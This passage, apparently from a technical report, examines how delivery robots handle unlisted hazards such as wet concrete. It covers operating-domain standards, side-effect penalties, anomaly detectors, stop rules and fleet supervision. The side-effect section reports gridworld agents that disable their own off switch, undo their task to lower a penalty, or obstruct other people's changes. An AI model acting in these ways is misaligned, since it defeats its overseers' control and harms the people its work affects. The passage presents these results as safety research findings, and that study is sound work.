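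The method also relies on engineers having already named the relevant assets and hazards. The backup controller is meant to take over in previously unseen situations, but the trigger is an estimated margin, and the model that estimates it was trained on scenarios built around known hazards. If none of those scenarios included wet concrete, the model might estimate a large margin on a flat, empty slab of it. Every command would then fall inside the envelope, and projection would leave it unchanged.

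More conventional risk assessment also depends on someone listing the hazards. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, assessed a small wheeled robot on a construction site, where wet concrete is common. They write that potential dangers "must be meticulously listed to minimize the risks". Only listed dangers receive an index, which is based on the danger's severity, how often people or things are exposed to it, its probability, and how easily someone could avoid or limit the damage.

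Belzile and colleagues assess dangers to workers, the robot and its environment separately, which would help delivery companies account for hazards such as a wet slab. They also repeat the assessment after each fix, because a fix can create new dangers. A delivery company that did the same would have to assess any rule that made its robot stop more often, including where the robot would stop.

Starting from assets, as Odinokov and Yavorskiy do, may also make the list easier to write. An engineer might never think of grain drying on a road, but could include "other people's belongings on the ground". If the simulator then covered the road with a wide enough variety of objects and materials, the robot might learn to avoid grain without anyone naming it.

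### What a taxonomy leaves out, and who is responsible

The main objection to all these methods is that a list of conditions includes only what its writers thought of. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, part of its guidance on assuring autonomous systems, warns that conditions missing from the operating domain may also be left out of the assurance process. Engineers use the same description to design tests, choose training data and set up simulations, so an omission affects all three. A company could test every combination in its taxonomy and report full coverage without ever testing its robot on wet concrete.

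ASAM accepts much of this. Its concept paper treats completeness as relative, because an author can place every attribute in a taxonomy inside or outside the domain, but the taxonomy can never be exhaustive. Updates help only with omissions that somebody has noticed. According to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the 2025 guide extends the attributes for motor vehicle types and vulnerable road users, but those additions don't cover unhardened concrete.

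A written description of where a robot may operate lets other people find gaps in it. ASAM gives an example in which a city expects dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, and a vehicle's description excludes all four. Comparing the two documents shows that the vehicle isn't ready for the city before it drives there. ASAM has since published a standard for writing descriptions in formats that software can read, which should make such comparisons easier. A farming district could add "crops on the road from August to October" to its description and ask each van company whether its vans can handle that.

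A description also helps settle who is responsible. Felske and colleagues explain that under ASAM's approach, the manufacturer has to supply a defined domain and the operator has to keep the vehicle inside it. If a van sinks into wet concrete, an investigator can ask whether the manufacturer claimed that the van could handle that surface. If it did, the claim was wrong; if it didn't, either the van failed to detect that it had left its domain or the operator sent it somewhere unsuitable. Beijing's Article 39 already includes the road surface and temporary road changes in the domain, so an investigator there could start from the declared domain.

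But this arrangement gives manufacturers a reason to write very narrow domains. A manufacturer that allowed only "clean, hardened, undamaged pavement" could blame the operator for almost any accident involving the ground, even though no city street stays in that condition for long. ISO's distinction between the design domain and the target domain partly guards against this. Before granting a permit, a city could require the company to list the conditions on its actual routes that fall outside the design domain and show how the van handles them.

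## Algorithms that penalize side effects nobody listed

Standards for operating domains depend on someone listing the conditions that a robot might meet. AI researchers have also tried approaches that don't need such a list. If a robot avoided making any change that its task didn't require, it would go around wet concrete and drying grain even if nobody had told it about either.

Researchers developed the main methods between 2016 and 2022 and tested them mostly in gridworlds, which are simulated boards where a program, called an agent, moves from square to square.

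### What researchers mean by a side effect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls, short out a socket or cause many other kinds of damage. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects".

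The most direct proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an impact regularizer, a penalty on any change an agent makes to its environment. The rationale is that side effects are likely to be bad on average, since people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

Researchers define side effects in different ways. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) uses a definition that covers changes in the real world whether or not they are bad. If a robot is penalized for all change, nobody has to specify what people mind, but the penalty also discourages harmless changes. Penalizing only undesired changes is better targeted, but the robot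 has to learn from people what they don't want.

The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues also classifies side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether they stop the agent from finishing its task. Ruts in a slab are avoidable, the robot can't repair them, and they don't stop the delivery. The survey notes that side effects that don't stop the task are hard to identify at design time. It also distinguishes observing an effect from recognizing it as undesirable. A robot with a rear camera could record the ruts it makes and still have no reason to avoid the next slab.

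### The penalty weight at which a robot detours

Suppose that a robot can cross a slab of fresh concrete at a cost of 10 or go around it at a cost of 16. An ordinary planner chooses to cross. An impact penalty changes the calculation to

total cost = task cost + β × d

where *d* measures how much the robot has changed the world and *β* is a weight that the designer chooses. If the detour changes nothing that counts, the robot takes it when

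10 + β × d > 16, or β > 6 / d

The methods differ mainly in how they calculate *d*.

**Relative reachability** measures how many situations the robot can no longer bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

d = (1 / |S|) × Σ max[R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0]

Here *S* is the set of all possible states of the world, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state *y* in *S*. The current state is *c*, and *b* is a baseline state. *R*(*x*; *y*) is the reachability of *y* from *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is the robot's highest possible probability of ever getting from *x* to *y*. Another version also lowers the score for states that take longer to reach. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

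In the simplest model of the street, the slab is either smooth or rutted and the robot can drive anywhere. Before crossing, the robot can reach every state, because it could rut the slab later. After crossing, it can't reach the half of the states in which the slab is smooth. So *d* is 0.5, and the robot detours if *β* is above 12.

An older measure checked only whether the robot could return to the baseline state, so breaking one vase counted as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability also penalizes further damage, but by less each time. If the model contains two slabs, rutting one makes half of the states unreachable, and rutting the other removes only another quarter. Protecting the second slab therefore takes a weight above 24. A robot with a weight of 15 would detour around the first slab, but if the first were already rutted, it would drive across the second.

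**Attainable utility preservation** measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and calculate

penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

The current state is *s*, the action is *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q_i* is the total reward the agent could still earn after that action if it pursued auxiliary goal *i* from then on. The task reward is *r*, and *λ* plays the same role as *β*. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals.

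Suppose the robot has five auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and one of them requires a smooth slab. Crossing the slab lowers that goal's value to zero and doesn't change the others. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 50, so the ratio is 0.2 and the robot detours if *λ* is above 30.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designer forgot. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, normally 30 at a time, and found that five were enough to produce careful behavior. An action that closes off many states affects many goals, so it will usually affect some of the goals in a random sample.

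More natural auxiliary goals, such as deliveries to 50 other customers, could work worse. The robot could still make all those deliveries after rutting the slab, so the penalty would be zero, even though the goal that matters here is the contractor's. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that an agent should explicitly consider its effects on others.

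### Choosing a baseline

A measure of change needs something to compare the world with. Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

| Baseline | The world as it… | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | was when the robot set out | Blocking harmless change |
| Inaction | would be if the robot had never acted | Undoing the task |
| Stepwise inaction | would be if the robot had skipped its last action | Missing delayed effects |

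Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state would resist changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. With relative reachability and a starting-state baseline, it took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would have been irreversible. A delivery robot with this baseline would have a reason to obstruct a crew about to pour concrete, since that change is also irreversible.

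*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) found similar behavior in more complex simulations, where new patterns kept appearing. The penalty led agents to destroy these patterns to bring the world closer to its initial state.

The inaction baseline removes this problem, since the sushi would have reached the person anyway, but it creates another for deliveries. If the robot had never set out, the parcel wouldn't be on the customer's doorstep, so the robot is penalized for every moment the parcel stays there. Once it has been rewarded for the delivery, it can reduce the penalty by taking the parcel back. In the corresponding gridworld, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break.

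Penalizing the same damage at every step also makes the weight hard to interpret. If eight steps remain after the robot ruts the slab, it incurs the penalty eight times, so a weight of 1.5 is enough to make it detour, whereas a single penalty would need a weight of 12. The same weight protects the slab less near the end of a route, when fewer steps remain.

Stepwise inaction penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the task later. But a direct comparison after one step can miss harm that takes time to appear. If a robot leaves a garden gate open, nothing else has changed at that moment, but the dog gets out two minutes later. Krakovna and colleagues handle this by simulating both versions of the world further into the future, with the agent doing nothing in each, which requires a model that can predict what the dog will do. *Avoiding Side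 Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition for a machine that is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. The car crashes if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee inside it adds no penalty compared with that baseline. For a robot on a railroad crossing, doing nothing means waiting for the train. A planner with that baseline could assign no penalty to almost any damage the robot did while leaving the tracks. Driving on to the nearest permitted stopping place would be a better baseline for a delivery robot, but someone would have to specify the permitted places. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues made a similar suggestion to start from a policy known to be safe and improve on it.

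### How the penalties performed in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in three small environments, averaging over 20 runs. They scaled the results so that 1 was the best possible score and 0 was the score for the undesired behavior. In the sushi environment, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. An agent penalized using relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines.

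In another environment, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. Taking the shortest path meant pushing the box into a corner, where it became permanently stuck. Agents with no penalty or with the older measure took that path and scored 0. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests with an agent that had a perfect model of its environment:

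| What the agent should avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Disabling its own off switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

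The comparison is somewhat unfair to relative reachability, because relative reachability was tested with the inaction baseline and attainable utility with the stepwise one. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses their design choices. Their own method did worse without a perfect model, and a version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step ahead.

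Too large a weight makes an agent useless. In these tests the episode ended when the agent reached its goal, which reduced every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty then equaled the scale, so finishing a task worth 1 earned

1 − λ

When the penalty weight *λ* was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large *λ* and lowering it until the agent does its job, which is safer than starting low and waiting for damage.

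The gridworld results probably make the weight look easier to choose than it is. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of *β* between 0.1 and 300 in each environment and kept the one that performed best. They measured performance with a score that was hidden from the agent but already included the side effect. A delivery company has no such score for a hazard that nobody has thought of. In *SafeLife 1.0*, penalties almost always reduced performance on the task, and no single weight was clearly best.

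Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, called the early results promising for some types of side effects but found that important problems remained. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) cautions developers against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

Exact relative reachability is also hard to compute because it compares every pair of states. A model that describes a street with only 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility needs only one set of values per auxiliary goal, so it should scale better.

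### Asking what the robot may change

A robot could also leave things alone until a person gives permission. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into free ones, which the agent may change, locked ones, which it may not, and unknown ones. The agent treats unknown features as locked. Its planner enforces this with the constraint

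x(s, a) = 0 for every state *s* in which a locked or unknown feature has changed

where *x*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.

A robot that lists the slab's surface as unknown will take the detour even if the penalty weight is zero. It then has a reason to ask whether it may cross the slab, because permission would save 6.

The agent chooses its questions to limit the most it could lose by not asking something else. Suppose that the robot could also cut across a lawn at a cost of 14, doesn't know whether that is allowed, and may ask only one question. It should ask about the slab, because it could then miss a saving of only 2 from crossing the lawn, whereas asking about the lawn could mean missing a saving of 6 from crossing the slab.

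Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. The robot could save effort by walking on the carpets but didn't know which ones it was allowed to dirty. Their algorithm always found questions as good as those found by an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

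In these tests, the person answering knew what mattered and had authority over it. On a public street, neither the customer nor the remote operator owns the slab, and an operator who sees only a flat gray surface on video may well say yes. The contractor would be the right person to ask, but the robot probably can't reach them.

If every route changes something unknown, the default rule permits none of them. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers look for the fewest questions the robot can ask to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

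### Reading preferences from an unmarked slab

People also leave evidence of what they care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a room with an intact vase in the middle. Someone has been walking around the room, so the vase is probably intact because that person avoided it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives an example closer to fresh concrete, a carpet beside a paved path. If nobody has stepped on the carpet, people must have gone out of their way to avoid it, so a robot should avoid it too.

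The algorithm looks for the preferences that best explain the present state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here *s₀* is the state the robot finds and *θ* is a set of weights for how much people value each feature of the world. The sum runs over every history *τ* that could have ended in *s₀*. The algorithm chooses the *θ* that makes *s₀* most likely, then adds those weights to the robot's task reward.

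A simplified version with two possibilities shows how this works for the slab. Suppose that if people mind marks on it, each passerby goes around with probability 0.95, and if they don't mind, each goes around with probability 0.5. The robot starts out thinking that both are equally likely. If *n* people have passed and left no footprints, the odds that people mind are

(0.95 / 0.5)ⁿ to 1

Suppose a rutted slab carries a penalty of 8 if people mind it. The robot should detour if 8 times the probability that they mind is more than 6. After one passerby leaves no footprints in the slab, this product is 5.2. After a second does the same, it rises to 6.3, so the robot should detour.

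Shah and colleagues tested the full algorithm in a series of small environments. It avoided the vase and avoided stepping on a moving toy train. An agent that tried to keep everything in its original state immediately broke the train to keep it in place. The algorithm also learned to put a fresh battery in the train. Agents penalized for change did not do this when their task didn't mention the train, because using up a battery counted as a side effect.

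The method failed when the vase stood far from any path the person would have taken. The agent could learn nothing from finding the vase intact there, and it broke the vase. A slab that a crew pours at night on an empty street poses the same problem, because *n* is zero.

Missing footprints are also evidence that people avoided the slab only if the robot already knows that the slab is wet, or at least that passersby would have marked it. Hardened concrete has no footprints however many people walk on it. Shah and colleagues gave their agent full knowledge of how its environment worked and acknowledged that this was unrealistic.

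### Limiting how much performance to give up

Designers may find it easier to say how long a detour they will accept than to choose a penalty weight. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, call this allowance the slack, *δ*. The agent first finds the best plan for its task, then looks for the plan with the fewest side effects among all those within *δ* of the best.

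Their algorithm calculates the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. It solves the task once normally and once with every harmful action disabled, and takes the difference:

δ = |10 − 16| = 6

If the company allows a slack of 6 or more, the robot detours. In the researchers' tests, the slack needed was typically no more than 15 percent of the task's cost. A company that used 15 percent as a general limit would allow a slack of only 1.5 here, and its robot would cross the concrete.

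The agent has to learn from feedback which actions are harmful. The researchers tested several kinds of simulated feedback on 15-by-15 grids. In one set of tasks, an agent pushed a box across a floor and could dirty a rug. In another, a vehicle could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The penalty was 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one.

Feedback on about 500 randomly chosen actions reduced the harm significantly. Corrections, in which a person interrupts the agent and shows it a better action, needed few examples, but someone had to watch the agent constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about places the demonstrator hadn't visited. A delivery company could collect corrections from its remote operators, but only for harms they notice.

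Several robots can also cause a side effect together, as when Coco's robots bunched up on a Chicago sidewalk. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the slack method to such cases. In two simulated domains, agents that coordinated caused less harm than agents that learned separately.

### A penalty can't protect what the robot doesn't represent

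All five methods can send the robot around the slab, but they require different knowledge:

| Method | The robot detours when | What it needs besides a model in which crossing ruts the slab |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | β > 12 | Which states it can reach from which |
| Attainable utility | λ > 30 | At least one goal that depends on the slab |
| Asking permission | Nobody has said it may cross | Someone entitled to answer |
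| Reading the scene | Two people have left no prints | How people behave and what marks they leave |
| Slack | δ ≥ 6 | Feedback that rutting the slab is bad |

The main objection to these methods is that they can't penalize changes the robot's model doesn't represent. A delivery robot's sensors usually can't detect whether concrete has set, so its model may contain only "concrete". In that model, the slab's state is the same before and after the robot crosses, so *d* is zero and the penalty is zero for any value of *β*. Random auxiliary goals don't help, because they are functions of the same states. The robot also can't ask permission to change a feature that its model lacks.

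In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that a penalty for side effects could depend heavily on how the designer represents the world. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this concern by removing the floor's surface type from the features their box-pushing agent could learn from. The agent then received a penalty for pushing the box in some places but not others, with no feature to explain the difference, and it became worse at learning to avoid harm.

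A calculation shows why more feedback wouldn't solve this. Suppose that 1 slab in 1,000 is wet and that ruining it costs 100. A robot that can't distinguish wet slabs from dry ones learns the average penalty for crossing concrete:

0.001 × 100 = 0.1

That is far below 6, so the robot crosses every slab, including the wet one. The penalty for damage would have to exceed 6,000 before the robot detoured, and it would then avoid all concrete, which makes up most of the sidewalk in many cities.

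One reply is to give the robot a broader model of the world. If the model included the appearance of the ground, and a rear camera compared each patch before and after the wheels crossed it, the robot wouldn't need a feature for wet concrete. The side-effect penalty would rise as soon as the first wheel left a rut, and the robot could back out before it ruined the rest of the concrete. The same feature could detect crushed grain. But it would also react to harmless tire marks, so the company would still have to decide which marks matter.

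People can also change the street so that the robot doesn't have to understand it. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping and score a possible change as

benefit = reduction in harm − cost of the change

If a contractor spends 5 on putting cones around a slab and prevents damage of 100, the benefit is 95. The robot treats the cones as obstacles and detours around them without any information about concrete. Cones are probably the most practical remedy for a wet slab, and many contractors already use them. But this moves the work from the delivery company to people who never asked for the robot. In the researchers' version, the person making the changes also sees samples of the agent's planned routes, which a contractor normally wouldn't.

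*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility to AI agents that write code or play text-based games, and adjusts the penalty weight automatically after each observed harm. A delivery fleet could adjust its penalty weight the same way only if somebody reported the ruined slabs.

None of these studies names a deployed robot fleet that uses such a penalty. Delivery companies publish little about how their planners score routes, so a fleet may use one without the public knowing. The experiments are also much simpler than sidewalk delivery. In their 2020 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues wrote that research still relied on toy domains, and they set up a public collection of real incidents so that other researchers could test methods on more realistic problems.

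## Detecting an unfamiliar situation and deciding whether to stop

A side-effect penalty can't protect wet concrete that the robot's model can't represent. The robot may still be able to detect that the scene ahead is unusual, and then stop or ask for help without identifying the hazard. An anomaly detector is software that flags inputs unlike those in a system's training and tests. It only gives a warning, so the company also has to decide what the robot does next.

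### Distance from familiar scenes

A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar scenes get similar numbers. The simplest detectors store the features from many ordinary drives, measure how far each new image lies from them, and raise an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

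Here *z* holds the features of the new image, *μ* is their average over the stored images, and *Σ* describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If a brightness feature usually varies by 10 and a texture feature by 1, a change of 5 is ordinary in brightness but very unusual in texture.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to models that turn images and instructions into robot arm movements. The method needs no examples of failure, which suits unlisted hazards. The paper also scores detectors on how early they raise the alarm, because an alarm is of little use after the robot has failed.

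Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe a detector that looks for the most similar scene in the robot's records:

score = −max over i of [ (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| |e|) ]

The new scene has features *e*, and stored scene *i* has features *eᵢ*. The score is −1 if a stored scene matches the new one perfectly, and it rises as the best match gets worse. In tests, accuracy depended more on the variety of the stored scenes than on their number, so a thousand more trips down the same street would add little.

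Distance-based detectors can miss a wet slab because it looks much like pavement after rain. They can also flag a new mural that has no effect on driving.

### Disagreement and thresholds

Another approach trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to be similar for familiar scenes and to differ for unfamiliar ones. If five networks estimate the chance that a surface is safe to drive on at 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the standard deviation is below 0.01. If the estimates are 0.95, 0.40, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.70, it is 0.27, which is a reason for the robot to stop. But because the networks share their training data, all five can give a high probability of safety to the same unsafe surface.

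Both kinds of detector need a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one with a statistical guarantee. An engineer collects scores from *n* normal scenes, sorts them from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new normal scene then exceeds the threshold with probability at most *α*. With 999 scenes and *α* = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th score.

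The guarantee limits false alarms on normal scenes, but it doesn't ensure that any hazard will be detected, because nobody can collect a representative sample of hazards that nobody has thought of. It also holds only if new scenes come from the same mix as the old ones, which may stop being true when the first snow falls.

The permitted false-alarm rate, *α*, also has to be very low. Sinha and colleagues used a cutoff that flags 5 percent of normal scenes, and suggested conformal prediction as a later improvement. Their detector can run 20 times a second, so a 5 percent rate would average one false alarm per second. A delivery van at 15 kilometers per hour takes 80 minutes to drive 20 kilometers, and the detector would make 96,000 checks in that time. To average one false alarm over that distance, *α* would have to be about 1 in 96,000, and the engineer would need at least 96,000 independent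 normal scenes. Successive video images are nearly identical, so in practice the false alarms would come in bursts and cause fewer separate stops.

### Judging a scene by its meaning

Some scenes are strange only because they combine familiar things in an unusual way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls these semantic anomalies. A bystander holding up police tape would be one.

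*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from a case in which a Tesla detected a stream of traffic lights that were cargo on the truck ahead. The paper's monitor uses one program to list the objects in view and where they are, such as "traffic light on a truck". A language model then reasons through the list and reports anything that might confuse the car.

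In a driving simulator, the monitor caught 92 percent of 50 anomalies but also raised false alarms on 22 percent of normal observations. Because it checked twice a second, it averaged one false alarm every 2.3 seconds. Most of the errors came from the program that listed the objects. With perfect descriptions, the language model caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8 percent.

The scoring counted one alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view as a catch, so a detector that raises alarms often will do well by luck. But a Mahalanobis detector with nearly the same false alarm rate, 21 percent, caught only 48 percent of anomalies, so luck can't explain the whole difference.

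The language model detected only 9 percent of the object detector's plain mistakes, while software that estimates a neural network's uncertainty detected 80 percent at a similar false alarm rate. A robot would benefit from using both methods.

### Driving while a slow model thinks

Language models can take seconds to answer, and a robot at 1.5 meters per second covers 9 meters in six seconds. Sinha and colleagues dealt with this by combining a fast detector with a slow one:

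1. The fast detector compares each scene with the robot's records.
2. If it raises an alarm, a language model starts to work out whether the anomaly is dangerous.
3. Until the answer arrives, the planner follows a path from which the robot can still reach each of several safe places.
4. The robot then goes on with its task or heads for the place the model chose.

In the third step, the robot usually slows down, because at high speed it would soon pass the turnoffs to its safe places. For a sidewalk robot, those places might be the last street corner and a wide spot beside a wall.

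In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the place the model chose. A planner that did not account for the model's delay reached it 23 percent of the time, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger did so 15 percent of the time. But the simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, while GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds when it reasoned step by step in timing tests. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only reaching the chosen place, and the model can choose a bad one. In a test with written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 percent of dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of harmless ones.

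Later tests on ground robots show similar delays. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports 125 trials in which a mobile robot sent images to outside services to check for hazards. The system was right in 114 trials, or 91.2 percent, but this figure doesn't separate missed hazards from false alarms. Answers took 2.5 to 25 seconds, with an average of 6. A sidewalk robot that kept moving during the longest delay would travel 38 meters.

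*TIC-VLA* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that keeps steering around people while its vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, is reasoning. With a small onboard computer, the robot succeeded in 75 percent of its runs, though it attempted each task only five times. It was navigating rather than looking for hazards, but the same design could keep a delivery robot under control while its model reasons.

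The best detection figures come from robot arms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses two detectors. One checks whether the robot's successive plans contradict each other, and the other is a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress. In a box-closing task, the two together caught every failure, with false alarms in 13 percent of successful runs. The vision-language model raised far fewer false alarms when it was given video than when it was given a single image, which can't show progress.

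A vision-language model can also locate a hazard. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) uses one to identify, from a single image, pairs of objects that shouldn't meet, along with a relation such as "avoid above". Software turns each pair into a region that a robot arm stays out of, even though the arm's controller has no information about hazards. A delivery robot could use the pair "wheels" and "fresh concrete" in the same way to go around the slab without stopping. The model would still have to recognize the fresh concrete, perhaps from the wooden forms and the workers beside it.

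### Why most stops would be needless

A detector that catches 95 percent of hazards can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real unlisted hazards are rare. Let *r* be the number of hazards per kilometer, *c* the share that the detector catches and *f* the number of false alarms per kilometer. The share of alarms that are real is

p = r × c / (r × c + f)

If a hazard comes once in 1,000 kilometers and false alarms come every 20 kilometers, a van has 0.95 real alarms and 50 false ones in 1,000 kilometers. So *p* is about 2 percent, and 98 percent of the stops are needless. (These rates are illustrative, as no company has published its own.)

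Catching every hazard would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. For that share to reach half, false alarms would have to become about 50 times rarer, or roughly one every 1,050 kilometers.

### Four responses in three places

A 2 percent chance of a hazard can be a good reason to stop in one place and a bad one in another. A robot should stop when the expected harm of going on exceeds the expected harm of stopping where it is. If driving into the hazard does harm *H* and stopping at that spot does harm *C*, the rule is

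stop if p × H > C, or p > C / H

The robot can also slow down, which gives it more time to detect the problem, or retreat to a known safe spot. The table uses invented harm points, with *p* at 2 percent. Driving into the hazard causes 200 points of harm at normal speed and 100 at low speed. Each action also causes some harm of its own, which depends on the place.

| Expected harm | Continue | Slow down | Retreat | Stop and call |
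|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sidewalk | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | **1** |
| Curb ramp, leaving the sidewalk | 4 | 3 | **2** | 10 |
| Railroad crossing, robot on the tracks | **4** | 7 | 6 | 67 |

The penalty for stopping is 1 point on the open sidewalk, where people can walk around the robot, and 10 points on the ramp, where a stopped robot may trap a wheelchair user in the street. On the ramp, the robot should therefore check behind itself and then back up onto the sidewalk.

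The 67 points for the railroad are based on an assumed penalty of 1,000 points for a collision and an assumed 6.7 percent chance of one during a two-minute stop, as in the earlier example of a line with a train every 30 minutes. On the railroad, the robot should therefore stop only if the alarm is at least 33 percent likely to be real, compared with 0.5 percent on the open sidewalk.

The answer changes if the thing ahead might be a person lying on the crossing. With *H* at 10,000 points, continuing would carry a penalty of 200 points, so stopping would be better than continuing, and backing out would be best. A distance-based detector can't tell these cases apart because it measures only how unusual the scene is. A language model might be able to estimate how bad the outcome would be.

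An alarm just before the tracks is much easier to deal with than one on the rails, because waiting there does little harm. Designers could make the detector more sensitive on the approach to a crossing and less sensitive on the rails.

Some software treats stopping as safe everywhere. *AURA* (2026) describes a system in which a person and a delivery robot share control, and a vision-language model judges when the person should take over. The model compares the robot's planned path with the person's and checks for collisions, restricted areas and wrong turns. The model's instructions state that a stopped robot has "no collision risk". This shortcut is reasonable on a sidewalk but wrong on railroad tracks. The system might still catch a bad stop, because a planned path that differs from the person's can also prompt a takeover.

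### How many vans one person can supervise

A hundred vans that each drive 100 kilometers a day cover 10,000 kilometers. At one false alarm per 20 kilometers, their supervisor would get 500 false alarms a day and about 10 real ones, or roughly one every 57 seconds in an eight-hour shift.

Neolix says its NeoClaw software lets one person manage more than 100 vans, up from about 10. Users direct the fleet in ordinary language, as in a chat, according to PulseAugur's *Neosilicates launches NeoClaw AI to manage 100+ autonomous delivery vehicles*, a machine-written summary of a company talk. The claim is about giving vans instructions, and the summary has no figures on how often vans need help or how quickly they get it. Neolix should be able to publish those figures, since Xie Jinghua, the executive who made the claim, also heads its safety center, according to Webull's *For the first time in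 the unmanned delivery vehicle industry*.

Neolix's vans probably drive much less than 100 kilometers a day. Internet Info Agency reported that in August 2026 the company had more than 27,000 vans that together drove over a million kilometers daily, which works out to about 37 kilometers each. The fleet's total was 220 million kilometers on August 20 and more than 260 million in late October, according to *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026). If both totals were up to date, the average may be even lower, at about 20 kilometers a day.

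At 37 kilometers per van, the supervisor of 100 vans would get about 185 false calls a day. Whether one person can handle that depends heavily on how long each call takes. If calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before the supervisor answers is

wait = u / (1 − u) × average call length

where *u* is the share of the shift that the supervisor spends on calls. With one-minute calls, *u* is 39 percent and the average wait is about 38 seconds. With two-minute calls, *u* is 77 percent and the wait is almost seven minutes. Neolix's ratio could therefore work for quick calls from vans parked at the curb, but it leaves little room for difficult ones. A van stuck on a curb ramp or a railroad would have to go to the front of the line.

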